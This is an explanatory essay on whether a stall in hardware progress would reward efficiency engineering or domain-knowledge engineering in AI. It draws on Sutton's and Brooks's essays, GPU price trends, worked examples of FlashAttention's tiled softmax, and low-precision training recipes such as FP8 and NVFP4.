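# Efficiency Engineering and Knowledge Engineering in AI: Which a Hardware Stall Would Reward

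## Two kinds of engineering and the question of a hardware stall

Efficiency engineering and knowledge engineering are two ways to improve an AI system without waiting for better computers. Efficiency engineers take a general learner, a system that learns from data or practice by a method not specific to one subject, and make it cheaper to train or run. Knowledge engineers write facts, rules or structure from one subject into a system, such as the value of a rook or the symptoms of a disease. The difference matters most in a hardware stall, when a dollar stops buying more computation each year and improvement must come from elsewhere. People who debate that prospect often assume that a stall would bring back human expertise, an assumption that goes back largely to a short 2019 essay.

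Most of the systems at issue are neural networks. A neural network is a long calculation, arranged in layers, that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the brightness of every pixel in a photograph into a score for each possible label. Each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results and passes them through a simple function. The parameters start out random, so the output is useless at first. During training, a program gives the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, works out whether slightly raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and adjusts each one accordingly. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Inference is the use of the trained network, with its parameters fixed.

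Engineers count the work in floating-point operations (FLOPs), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. The plainest kind of network uses every parameter in about one multiplication and one addition for each short piece of text it processes, so a network with a billion parameters needs roughly two billion FLOPs per piece. A chip's price-performance is its speed, in FLOPs per second, divided by its price. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts this for graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most of this work.

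### Sutton's argument

In his essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton argues that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that can use large amounts of computation have beaten methods built on human understanding of the subject by a large margin. He says that researchers have repeatedly built what they know into a system, which helps at once and pleases them, but then the gains level off. Eventually someone overtakes them by using far more computation for search (trying out huge numbers of possibilities) or learning.

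He gives four examples. Deep search beat the world chess champion in 1997, and the same thing happened in Go twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods in the 1970s outdid systems built on knowledge of phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and shapes.

Sutton attributes this pattern to the exponentially falling cost of a unit of computation, and the argument depends heavily on that cause. The trend generalises Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Within a single research project, the available computing power is roughly fixed, and expertise is the quickest route to a better result. Slightly later, much more computation becomes available, and the method that can use it performs better. Sutton concedes that researchers could in principle both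 add expertise and make use of more computation, but time spent on one is lost to the other, and hand-written knowledge tends to complicate a method until it can no longer make good use of extra computation.

The history is more mixed than the essay suggests. In notes on the essay, Michael Nielsen points out that Deep Blue, the 1997 chess machine, examined roughly 200 million positions a second and also judged them by some 8,000 features, many drawn from expert analysis. One feature concerned the value of a rook behind a pawn that could capture an enemy pawn, and it mattered in the second game against Kasparov. Nielsen guesses, without claiming evidence, that a purely self-taught system of the later kind, running on 1997 hardware, would have lost badly to Deep Blue. He also complains that the essay's word "ultimately" gives no guidance to anyone planning for the next five or ten years.

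Sutton writes in a parenthesis that if computation were constant, human knowledge would be "one of the only ways to improve performance". He was explaining why researchers behave as they do, and "one of" leaves room for other ways, so it would be unfair to treat the remark as a forecast of what a hardware stall would reward. But it is easy to read that way, and Nielsen draws that inference when he expects Sutton's lesson to lose force gradually as Moore's law declines.

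The parenthesis leaves out the possibility of making the same hardware do more. A programmer who rewrites the inner loop of a training program so that it finishes in half the time can do twice as much training on the same chip, without adding any knowledge of chess or speech. Researchers express such an improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which it cuts the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. By Sutton's division, this work belongs with the general methods, since it gets more out of them. Programmers could do it just as well if chips stopped improving.

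### Brooks's reply

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied with *A Better Lesson* about a week after Sutton published. His six numbered objections involve both kinds of engineering.

Two of them concern knowledge of a subject. The best-known networks for labelling images use convolution, a design into which people have built the idea that an object can appear anywhere in the frame. Brooks argues that a network would need many orders of magnitude more training to learn this from scratch. The same networks lack other abilities that people rely on, such as colour constancy, the ability to see a surface as the same colour under different light. He cites a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with bits of tape on it for a 45-mile-an-hour speed limit sign. People do not make that error, because they know that stop signs are red.

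Three more concern resources and hardware rather than any particular subject. Networks need up to billions of examples where a person may need a handful, and training many of them takes more computation than universities have. Moore's law is slowing, and Brooks reports that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip going from one year to twenty. Power is also a limit, since self-driving cars use about 2,500 watts for computation and a human brain uses 20. Chip designers who respond with special-purpose hardware have to find ways to cut power without changing the result of the calculation. That fairly describes efficiency engineering, although Brooks presents it as a drawback because he expects each new problem to need a new chip.

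The remaining objection is that somebody has to design the network and the training procedure, so human ingenuity has moved rather than disappeared. This is true, but it weakens Sutton's claim less than it seems to. Sutton warned against building in what people have discovered about a subject; he did not say that learning systems design themselves. A person who invents a better training procedure needs ingenuity but may know nothing about traffic signs. Brooks is right to count everything a solution requires, including this design work. But by calling it all "human ingenuity", he merges the work of designing learning methods with the work of building in knowledge of a subject, which Sutton's parenthesis had also failed to separate.

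Brooks's remark about training data is harder to dismiss. He counts labelling millions of pictures as building knowledge in, because the labellers are encoding what they want the system to learn. Each label does state a fact about one picture, but the labeller need not know how she recognises a stop sign, whereas someone who programs a colour-constancy stage must have worked out a theory of how colour constancy works. From here on, "knowledge engineering" means writing down the facts, rules or structure themselves, rather than labelling examples.

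### A test in two parts

In most cases, a change is efficiency engineering if it contains no information about the subject and would help, unchanged, in an unrelated one. It is knowledge engineering if it contains such information and would not help elsewhere without modification.

Efficiency engineering takes two forms. An implementation change computes the same function, or nearly the same, using fewer resources. One example is a faster kernel, the small program that carries out one operation on the chip. Another is a format that stores each number in four bits and so allows only sixteen values. A method change alters the learner so that it needs fewer operations. A new optimizer, the rule by which training adjusts the parameters, does this if it reaches the same accuracy in fewer steps.

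| Change | States something about the subject? | Helps unchanged in an unrelated subject? | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster kernel | No | Yes | Efficiency (implementation) |
| Four-bit number format | No | Yes | Efficiency (implementation) |
| New optimizer | No | Yes | Efficiency (method) |
| Convolution | Yes, something very general | In some subjects | Borderline |
| Chess opening book (a stored list of good first moves) | Yes | No | Knowledge |
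| Medical rule ("fever and stiff neck: consider meningitis") | Yes | No | Knowledge |

Sutton and Brooks each claim convolution in support of their own argument. Suppose a layer takes a picture of 100 by 100 pixels and produces an output of the same size. If every output depends on every pixel through its own parameter, the layer has 10,000 times 10,000 parameters, or 100 million, and does as many multiplications. A convolutional layer slides one small grid, say three by three, across the picture and uses the same nine parameters at every position. It therefore has only nine parameters to learn, and it does about 90,000 multiplications, roughly a thousandth as many.

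The saving from convolution, which looks like efficiency, depends on the assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of assumption an inductive bias. It holds for photographs and fairly well for recorded sound, which is why convolution works on both. It fails for a table of patient records, where the age column is next to the blood pressure column only because someone entered them in that order.

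Sutton's essay seems inconsistent here. He says approvingly that modern vision networks use only convolution and certain kinds of invariance, but a few paragraphs later he lists symmetries among the things people should not build in. The assumption behind convolution is a symmetry, as are many of the assumptions that physicists build into their networks. The sensible reading is that the test gives a scale. The more subjects an assumption fits, the closer it is to efficiency engineering, and the less a system's builders risk by making it.

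### Three situations that people call a stall

In one kind of stall, price-performance goes flat, so a dollar buys the same number of FLOPs next year as this year, but firms spend more and the biggest training runs keep growing. A company that can triple its spending still gets more computation, while a university group with a fixed grant gets no more than before. Nielsen included greater willingness to pay in his list of reasons to expect more computation. He wrote that it is not strictly a matter of cost per unit, but that in practice it works in favour of Sutton's argument.

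A limit on chip supply differs from a stall in chip improvement, because chip designs may keep improving while factories cannot make enough chips or a government restricts their export. Buyers then wait or bid against one another, and the price of existing chips rises. The shortage affects firms unevenly, since those with long contracts hardly feel it, and it can end within a year or two.

Flat total computation is the most severe case. Better chips, bigger budgets and more factories add nothing to the total, and the field has the same number of FLOPs to use every year. Only this case fits the word "constant" in Sutton's parenthesis.

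### What the prices show

The most recent careful measurement comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing. It covers 24 chip models sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the chips sold by what buyers paid, adjusted for inflation. Performance per dollar rose about 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, which used a different measure, found doubling times of 2.46 years for GPUs in general and 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. These figures show no sign of the twenty-year doubling that worried Brooks, though his number concerned computation on a single chip rather than its price.

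Epoch multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long therefore gets the same score. This keeps the gain from shorter numbers, which is efficiency engineering, out of the hardware trend.

The rise was uneven. Price-performance grew only 6% a year from 2023 to the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled in a year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation took over new spending. The gap between two chip generations can apparently produce eighteen nearly flat months, which an observer in the summer of 2024 could reasonably have mistaken for a stall.

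Epoch's quarterly figures also show that growth in the computing power sold came more from higher spending than from better performance per dollar. Spending on the chips in its data rose from about $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, a factor of 16, while performance per dollar rose by a factor of 2.5. Together, these increased the computing power sold per quarter by a factor of about 40. If performance per dollar had not improved, the same spending would still have bought 16 times as much computing power as at the start of the period.

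These numbers cover purchase prices and theoretical peak speed. They exclude the cost of servers and, as Our World in Data notes of its own series, of electricity and cooling. They also stop before 2026, when buying or renting a given chip became much more expensive.

Memory was a large part of the reason. AI servers need a lot of DRAM, the standard working memory, and HBM, a faster version that manufacturers stack in layers beside the processor. Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) cites estimates from the research firm TrendForce that contract prices for conventional DRAM rose 45–50% in the last quarter of 2025, and a forecast that they would rise another 90–95% in the next. Prices then rose about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and about 40% in the third, according to IT之家's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026). If the first-quarter forecast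 held, prices rose about sevenfold in a year.

Memory contract prices have since risen more slowly. *AI Server Growth Demand Supports Q4 Memory Contract Price Uptrend* (Shanghai Metals Market, 2026) reports that TrendForce expected an increase of 10–15% for the fourth quarter. The shortage may still change chip design. IT之家 relays reports that Nvidia was considering eight layers of HBM instead of twelve for a coming processor. That would cut each chip's memory by a third, so the same supply could serve 50% more chips.

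Prices for finished hardware then rose too. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation GPU cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025. In 2026, when The New Indian Express published *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*, the GPU cost $16,000. A dollar spent on that model therefore bought a little over half as much computation as at launch.

GPU rents show a similar pattern, with more noise. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that the price of a one-year contract for an H100, the main GPU of the generation before Blackwell, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, and that on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of GPU. Between January and late October 2026, rents rose 160% for the H200, 120% for the newer B200 and 35% for the H100, according to figures from the price tracker Ornn cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher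 Overnight*. A dollar spent renting a B200 therefore bought 55% less computation than at the start of the year. Short-term quotes fluctuate a lot, however. In May, Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that Ornn's H100 price had risen 63% in a single month.

The market then loosened. According to an index cited in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*, the B300, a later Blackwell chip, rented for $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, compared with $4.55 a year earlier. Prices fell partly because new American export rules left data centres in Asia with capacity meant for Chinese customers.

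NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？* reports a more dramatic claim by an executive at one firm that multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had dropped 30–40% within weeks. This is weak evidence of a collapse, since it is one executive's account and index providers saw relatively stable prices. 聯合新聞網's *周末鬼故事多一則？* reports a suggestion that the brokers' stories reflect misallocated capacity more than a lack of demand.

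This looks like a supply limit that is now easing, not an end to improvement in the chips. But for most of 2026 renters faced conditions close to a hardware stall, or worse, and the price of using AI models still fell. Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *AI* (2026), drawing on Axios, attributes the fall to cheap open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. Over a longer period, *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of five to ten a year, far faster than 49% better hardware could account for. Efficiency engineering is the obvious candidate for much of the difference, but prices alone cannot show how much, because they also fall when companies sell below cost to win customers.

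## FlashAttention: the same calculation with less memory traffic

Timing a program on a single chip can show how much progress efficiency engineers have made, which falling prices cannot. FlashAttention is a kernel that carries out one step of a language model several times faster than earlier code, with the same result. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first version, and new versions have followed for later generations of Nvidia chips.

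The step is called attention. It belongs to the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all language models, and it combines information from different places in a text. A program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token the network computes three lists of d numbers, called the query, the key and the value, where d is usually 64 or 128. For a text of N tokens this gives three tables, Q, K and V, with N rows and d columns each. Attention is then:

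S = QKᵀ / √d

P = softmax(S), row by row

O = PV

The first line produces a score for every pair of tokens. For each score, the program multiplies one token's query by another's key, number by number, adds up the products and divides by √d, which stops scores from growing with the length of the lists. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for the row, which turns each row into positive weights that add up to one. The last line uses these weights to average the values. A model runs many of these calculations, called heads, side by side, each with its own Q, K and V.

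S and P take up a lot of memory because each has N rows and N columns. For 8,192 tokens, each table has about 67 million entries per head, which take about 134 MB at two bytes per entry. Q, K and V take about 2 MB each when d is 128.

The A100, the data-centre GPU that Dao and colleagues used, has 40–80 GB of HBM, which delivers 1.5–2.0 terabytes a second. It also has 108 small processors, each with 192 KB of on-chip memory that is about ten times as fast as HBM. The on-chip memory totals only about 21 MB, less than a sixth of the size of the table, so the plain method writes S to HBM, reads it back to compute P, writes P, and reads P back to compute O.

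These four transfers of 134 MB take at least 0.27 milliseconds at 2 terabytes a second. When d is 128, the two matrix multiplications need about 34 billion FLOPs, which an A100 would finish in 0.11 milliseconds at its peak of roughly 310 trillion FLOPs a second. So the chip spends most of its time waiting for data.

Engineers call such work memory-bound, and they call work compute-bound when the arithmetic takes longer than fetching the data. Which one a program is depends on how many FLOPs it does for each byte it moves. In the roofline model, which Berkeley Lab teaches to programmers, a program can run no faster than the lower of two limits: the chip's peak speed, and the memory speed multiplied by the FLOPs per byte. By the figures above, an A100 needs about 155 FLOPs per byte to reach its peak. Large matrix multiplications can reach that ratio, but softmax does only a few operations on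 each number it reads.

Earlier researchers had mostly tried to reduce the arithmetic, for example with sparse attention, which skips many of the token pairs. Dao and colleagues point out that many of these approximations were no faster in practice, because their designers had counted FLOPs and ignored memory traffic.

### Computing softmax in pieces

Working on one small tile of the table at a time would avoid writing the scores to HBM. Softmax makes this difficult because each weight depends on the total for the whole row. Programs also subtract the row's largest score from every score before raising e to that power, because large powers would overflow the number format. The subtraction cancels out in the division, but finding the largest score also depends on the whole row.

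FlashAttention gets around this by keeping a running maximum and a running sum for each row, together with the output so far. In outline it works like this:

1. Load a block of keys and values from HBM into on-chip memory.
2. Load a block of queries, with the running figures for their rows.
3. Compute the tile of scores for these queries and keys, on the chip.
4. If a row of the tile contains a new maximum, multiply the old sum and old output by e^(old maximum − new maximum), which puts them on the new scale.
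5. Add the tile's exponentials to the sum and its weighted values to the output, then discard the tile.
6. Repeat until every query has met every key, and divide each output by its sum.

The 2022 version does the division in step 6 after every tile instead of once at the end, with the same result.

A row of four scores is enough to check the method. Suppose the scores are 2, 0, 3 and 2, and the values, for simplicity single numbers, are 10, 20, 30 and 40. The ordinary method subtracts the maximum, 3, and gets exponentials of 0.368, 0.050, 1 and 0.368, which add up to 1.786. The values weighted by these exponentials add up to 49.4, so the output is 49.4 / 1.786, or 27.7. The tiled method sees only the first two scores, then only the last two:

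| Stage | Maximum | Sum of exponentials | Weighted sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tile (2, 0) | 2 | 1.135 | 12.7 |
| First tile, multiplied by e^(2−3) = 0.368 | 3 | 0.418 | 4.7 |
| Second tile (3, 2) | 3 | 1.368 | 44.7 |
| Total | 3 | 1.786 | 49.4 |

The totals match, and so does the output of 27.7. On a real chip the last digits can differ slightly, because adding rounded numbers in a different order changes the rounding error.

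Training also needs a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter affected the error. The plain method keeps S and P in memory for this. FlashAttention keeps only the output and each row's maximum and sum, and recomputes the scores tile by tile during the backward pass. The extra arithmetic takes less time than fetching S and P from memory would.

Dao and colleagues measured this trade on an A100, using a medium-sized version of GPT-2, an early language model, and texts of 1,024 tokens. FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic than the plain method, but it cut HBM traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. They also proved that no method of computing exact attention can reduce HBM traffic by more than a constant factor below FlashAttention's across all sizes of on-chip memory. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), a survey of attention methods, notes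 that the arithmetic still grows with the square of the text length.

### Speeds from 2022 to 2026

A faster attention kernel speeds up a whole training run by less than it speeds up attention, because training includes other computation. In 2022, FlashAttention made attention in GPT-2 up to 7.6 times faster, and training the model about three times faster than with common implementations. With BERT-large, a language model trained on shorter texts, training was only 15% faster than the existing speed record, which was a harder baseline because engineers had already tuned that code for a competition.

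The saved memory also made longer inputs practical. In the Path-X test, a network receives a picture as a string of about 16,000 pixels and must judge whether a path joins two points. The first transformer to beat chance used FlashAttention and scored 61.4%, without being given any knowledge of paths.

Utilization, the share of a chip's peak speed that a program reaches, is the best way to compare later versions. centron's *FlashAttention 4*, a guide from a hosting company, puts FlashAttention-2 at 50–73% of an A100's peak and about twice the speed of the first version, which implies roughly 25–37% for the original. The guide and the software company Modular both give 75% for FlashAttention-3 on an H100. Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026), who developed FlashAttention-4, measured its utilization on a B200, a Blackwell chip, in *FlashAttention-4*.

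| Version | Chip | Best speed, trillion FLOPs a second | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention (2022) | A100 | – | about 25–37% (inferred) |
| FlashAttention-2 (2023) | A100 | about 225 | 50–73% |
| FlashAttention-3 (2024) | H100 | about 740 | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 (2026) | B200 | 1,613 | 71% |

The speeds in the table are best cases for two-byte numbers. Speed rose about sevenfold between the second version and the fourth, but utilization barely changed, so nearly all the gain came from faster chips.

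FlashAttention-4 was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, Nvidia's own library of tuned routines, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a version written in Triton, a language that makes GPU programming easier. Zadouri and colleagues worked with Nvidia to add some of their techniques to cuDNN, and newer releases of the library are about as fast as FlashAttention-4.

The most recent improvement, in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026), is smaller. Its kernel was on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 across 24 settings on a B200, with texts of up to 32,768 tokens. Most language models use causal attention, in which each token may use only earlier ones. In that case, the new kernel's backward pass was 8% faster but its forward pass was 1.5% slower.

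Utilization cannot pass 100%, because the peak is what the chip would do if its matrix units worked on every tick of its clock. A B200 has 148 processors that can each do 8,192 FLOPs per tick, and its clock ticks 1.85 billion times a second, so its peak is about 2.25 quadrillion FLOPs a second. A program running at 71% of that peak can get at most 1.4 times faster by keeping the units busier. Further speedups require changing the work itself, for instance by using shorter numbers, for which the chip has a higher peak, or by computing fewer scores.

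### Why a new chip needs a new kernel

Utilization did not keep rising from version to version, because chip designers do not speed up every part of a chip equally. From the H100 to the B200, they doubled the matrix multiplication each processor can do per clock cycle but left the exponential unit at 16 operations per cycle and the on-chip memory at 128 bytes per cycle.

For a tile of 128 queries and 128 keys, with d also 128, an H100 needs 2,048 clock cycles for the multiplications and 1,024 for the exponentials. A program that does both at once can therefore finish the exponentials while the multiplications are still running. On a B200 both need 1,024 cycles, so any delay in the exponentials delays everything else. In the backward pass, the bottleneck is on-chip memory access, which takes 3,328 cycles for a tile of the same size, compared with 2,560 for the multiplications.

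Zadouri and colleagues wrote a kernel that alternates between two tiles, computing softmax for one while the matrix units work on the other. It computes 10–25% of the exponentials with a polynomial, on units that would otherwise be mostly idle. The polynomial is off by up to 0.009%, but rounding the result to the two-byte format introduces errors of up to 0.4% anyway. The kernel also skips the rescaling in step 4 unless the maximum has risen a lot, which is safe because the final division corrects for the skipped rescaling. In the backward pass, pairs of processors share data, which reduces the on-chip memory time to 2,688 ticks.

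FlashAttention-3 does not run at all on the newer Blackwell chips because their matrix instructions differ from the H100's, according to PyTorch, the project behind a widely used machine-learning library. Chips of a single generation can differ too. *MpFA* (2026) reports that kernels for the Blackwell chip in a consumer graphics card cannot make full use of the data-centre version. The later B300 computes exponentials twice as fast, so some of the work that went into FlashAttention-4 is probably unnecessary there.

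In a hardware stall, kernel programmers would lose much of their usual work, which is getting the available speed out of each new chip. They could keep refining code for the same chip, but they would find fewer and fewer improvements. *AVO* (2026), a paper on automated search for better programs, describes FlashAttention-4 as already highly optimized, with further gains requiring deep hardware expertise and a lot of repetitive debugging.

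### How much slow code can gain

Much larger gains are possible where nobody has tuned the code. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) argue in *There's plenty of room at the Top* that as transistors stop shrinking, software, algorithms and chip architecture can supply much of the improvement in performance. Their best-known example is a four-line Python program that multiplies two large matrices. According to Mytton, in *Paper notes*, rewriting it in C, a language that compiles to machine instructions, made it 47 times faster. Parallel loops, vector instructions (which process several numbers at once) and other features of the Intel processor brought the total speedup to 62,806 times.

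In an MIT course's version of this exercise, *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication* (Chen, 2025), a Python program takes almost six hours to multiply two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices. It reaches 0.00075% of the machine's peak speed, which leaves room for a speedup of more than 100,000 times. Part of the waste is memory traffic, as with attention. The C program has three nested loops, which a programmer can put in any order without changing the result. The best order is about 17 times as fast as the worst because the data it needs is in fast memory more often.

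The 62,806-fold speedup is a weak guide to what software could do for AI in a stall, because it started from a Python program that used less than a hundred-thousandth of the machine's capacity. FlashAttention-4 already uses 71% of a B200's. There is surely plenty of slow code elsewhere in AI, in new methods not yet optimized and in the parts of a system that run between the big kernels, but engineers tune the most heavily used calculations first. Leiserson and colleagues expect the gains from software to be uneven and sporadic, with diminishing returns.

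### Applying the two-part test

FlashAttention contains no information about language. It takes three tables of numbers and returns a fourth, and it gives the same speedup whether the rows stand for words, pixels or amino acids. Even the causal version encodes only that the rows have an order. It is efficiency engineering by the two-part test, and it changes only the implementation, since the output is the same apart from rounding. Sparse attention is a method change because it leaves out some scores and therefore computes a different result.

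The kernel's developers need a great deal of expertise, but in processors and memory. Their work is also tied to particular hardware and to one operation, so the speedup applies whatever subject a model is working on, but only to attention on that hardware. If researchers replaced attention with something else, the kernel would be useless, whereas a better optimizer might still help. Some of this work is getting easier. FlashAttention-4 is written in a language embedded in Python, which cut the time to compile a forward-pass kernel from 55 seconds to 2.5, and its developers report that people with a few months of GPU experience can now extend it.

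## Training and running models with four-bit numbers

A kernel that already runs at 71% of a chip's peak speed can still get faster if it uses shorter numbers. Engineers have usually trained language models in BF16, a format with 16 bits per number. Quantization replaces these numbers with shorter ones, which have fewer possible values but take up less memory. Chips with suitable circuits also multiply them faster.

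### Scale factors and outliers

Four bits can represent the integers from −7 to 7. To store a weight (a parameter that multiplies one of a layer's inputs), a program divides it by a scale factor and rounds the result to the nearest integer. To use the weight, the program multiplies the integer by the scale factor, which recovers the original weight with some rounding error.

If the weights 0.12, −0.5, 0.31 and 4.0 share a scale factor, it has to be 4.0 / 7, or 0.571, so that the largest weight becomes 7. If the program stores 4.0 separately, the scale factor for the other three can be 0.5 / 7, or 0.071.

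| Weight | Integer, shared scale | Restored | Integer, 4.0 kept apart | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.143 |
| −0.5 | −1 | −0.571 | −7 | −0.5 |
| 0.31 | 1 | 0.571 | 4 | 0.286 |
| 4.0 | 7 | 4.0 | – | 4.0 |

With the shared scale, 0.12 rounds to zero and 0.31 nearly doubles. Engineers call a value like 4.0 an outlier. Storing it separately cuts the largest error from 0.26 to 0.024.

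Handling every outlier separately would slow a chip down, so newer formats give each small block of numbers its own scale factor. An outlier then reduces precision only within its own block. Nvidia's paper *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025) describes two such four-bit formats that its Blackwell chips support. Both can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 6 and their negatives. In MXFP4, each block of 32 numbers has a scale factor that must be a power of two. If the ideal factor is just above a power of two, rounding up almost doubles it, and the values 4 and 6 go unused. NVFP4 uses blocks of 16, allows scale factors between powers of two, and adds one more factor for the whole table.

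A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 GB at 16 bits per weight and 35 GB at four, or about 39 GB including NVFP4's block scales. The four-bit version fits on one 80 GB A100. It also generates text faster, because an ordinary model reads all its weights from memory for every token it produces. At 2 terabytes a second, reading 140 GB takes 70 milliseconds and reading 39 GB takes about 20.

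### Quantizing a finished model

The easiest approach is to train a model in 16 bits and quantize it afterwards, and the loss in accuracy can be small. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares the 16-bit and NVFP4 versions of an Nvidia model on 13 benchmarks. The four-bit version scored higher on four, the same on two and lower on seven, with an average drop of 0.15 points. The largest drop was from 24.4 to 22.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work.

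Rounding does more harm to models trained on more data. In *Scaling Laws for Precision* (2024), Kumar, Ankner and colleagues found that the harm grows with the number of training tokens per parameter, and grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. Past a certain point, more training data makes the quantized model worse. They suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so changing them does more harm. Ouyang and colleagues reached a similar result, according to a summary in *How Numerical Precision Affects Arithmetical Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs* (2024).

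Quantizing a finished model does not reduce the cost of training it. Quantization-aware training does not reduce that cost either. It rounds the weights during training so that the model adapts to the rounding, but it still multiplies in 16 bits. Training becomes cheaper only if both numbers in each multiplication have fewer bits, which requires also rounding the activations (the outputs of each layer) and the gradients (which determine how far to adjust each parameter).

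### DeepSeek-V3's eight-bit recipe

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its DeepSeek-V3 model mostly with eight-bit numbers (FP8) on Nvidia's H800 chips. The large matrix multiplications use eight-bit inputs, which in theory doubles their speed. Each group of 128 activations shares a scale factor, as does each 128-by-128 block of weights. Attention, the first and last layers and a few other sensitive parts stay in 16 or 32 bits.

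The program also keeps a master copy of every weight in 32 bits. A single training step changes a weight by much less than the gap between neighbouring eight-bit values, so without the master copy most changes would be lost to rounding.

DeepSeek's engineers also had to work around the H800 chip's limited precision when adding numbers. Each output of a matrix multiplication is a sum of thousands of products, and the chip kept only about 14 bits of the running total. In a test with sums of 4,096 products, this caused errors of up to nearly 2%. After every 128 products, their kernel therefore moves the partial sum to another part of the chip and adds it to a 32-bit total there.

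According to *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), DeepSeek first tried the recipe on two smaller models, with 16 billion and 230 billion parameters. After about a trillion tokens, the loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was within 0.25% of the loss with BF16. Loss varies by about that much between runs by chance. But *To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) argues that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own kernels if earlier eight-bit methods had been stable enough to save money.

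### Nvidia's four-bit training runs

In a 2025 study, Nvidia trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens in NVFP4, and again in FP8 for comparison. The four-bit model's loss was less than 1% higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run, but slightly more than 1.5% higher near the end, when training programs make smaller adjustments. On MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the four-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The four-bit model did worse at programming, averaging 56.7% against 59.5%, though Nvidia suspects that part of this difference is noise.

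The recipe has four parts, and removing any of them made the loss worse:

- About 15% of the layers, mostly at the end of the network, stay in BF16. When Nvidia quantized every one of these layers, training diverged, meaning that the loss rose instead of falling.
- A Hadamard transform mixes neighbouring numbers to spread out the outliers. Applied to the four weights above, a simple version gives 1.97, −1.54, −2.35 and 2.16, which are much closer in size. The program transforms both inputs of a multiplication, so the effect cancels out in the result.
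- Weights share scale factors in square blocks, so that they round to the same values when the backward pass reads the table by columns instead of rows.
- Gradients use stochastic rounding. The program rounds 2.3 up to 3 with a probability of 30% and down to 2 otherwise, which is right on average. Ordinary rounding would always give 2, and the errors would add up over many steps.

This study provides little evidence about speed. According to a later Nvidia paper, *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the study only simulated four-bit arithmetic by rounding numbers to four bits and then multiplying them in BF16.

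Nvidia has since used real four-bit arithmetic in much larger runs. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a model trained on 25 trillion tokens, with 120 billion parameters, about 12 billion of which are active for each token. By the end of training, 7% of its parameters had a gradient of exactly zero, so they received no signal from the data. In a matched test on a smaller model, NVFP4 produced about three times as many zero gradients as BF16.

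The model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) is even larger, with 550 billion parameters, 55 billion of them active, and was trained on 20 trillion tokens. Nvidia copied the partly trained model at three points, continued training each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, and found an average gap of less than 0.4% from the four-bit run. This is weaker evidence than training a second model entirely in BF16, which Nvidia did not do, because each copy started from weights produced by four-bit training and would have inherited any lasting damage.

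Training diverged twice. The first time, after about 8 trillion tokens, the engineers traced the problem to adding up some gradients in 16 bits instead of 32, a change they had made to save time. They never found the cause of the second divergence, at around 16 trillion tokens. Switching everything to BF16 did not fix it, so four-bit rounding was probably not the immediate cause. They went back to an earlier point, began shrinking the adjustments to the weights sooner, and ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

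In *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) combined the best parts of several recipes and made full comparisons with BF16 on two smaller models.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Compared with | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek trials, eight-bit | 16 and 230 billion | about 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.25% |
| Nvidia, 2025 | 12 billion | 10 trillion | FP8 | under 1%, then just over 1.5% |
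| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion (3 active) | 1 trillion | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 550 billion (55 active) | 20 trillion | BF16 continuations | under 0.4% on average |

Even with the improved recipe, the 8-billion-parameter model diverged after 300 billion tokens when every layer was in four bits. Short tests can also be misleading, because the ranking of the recipes did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker ones often looked better at first.

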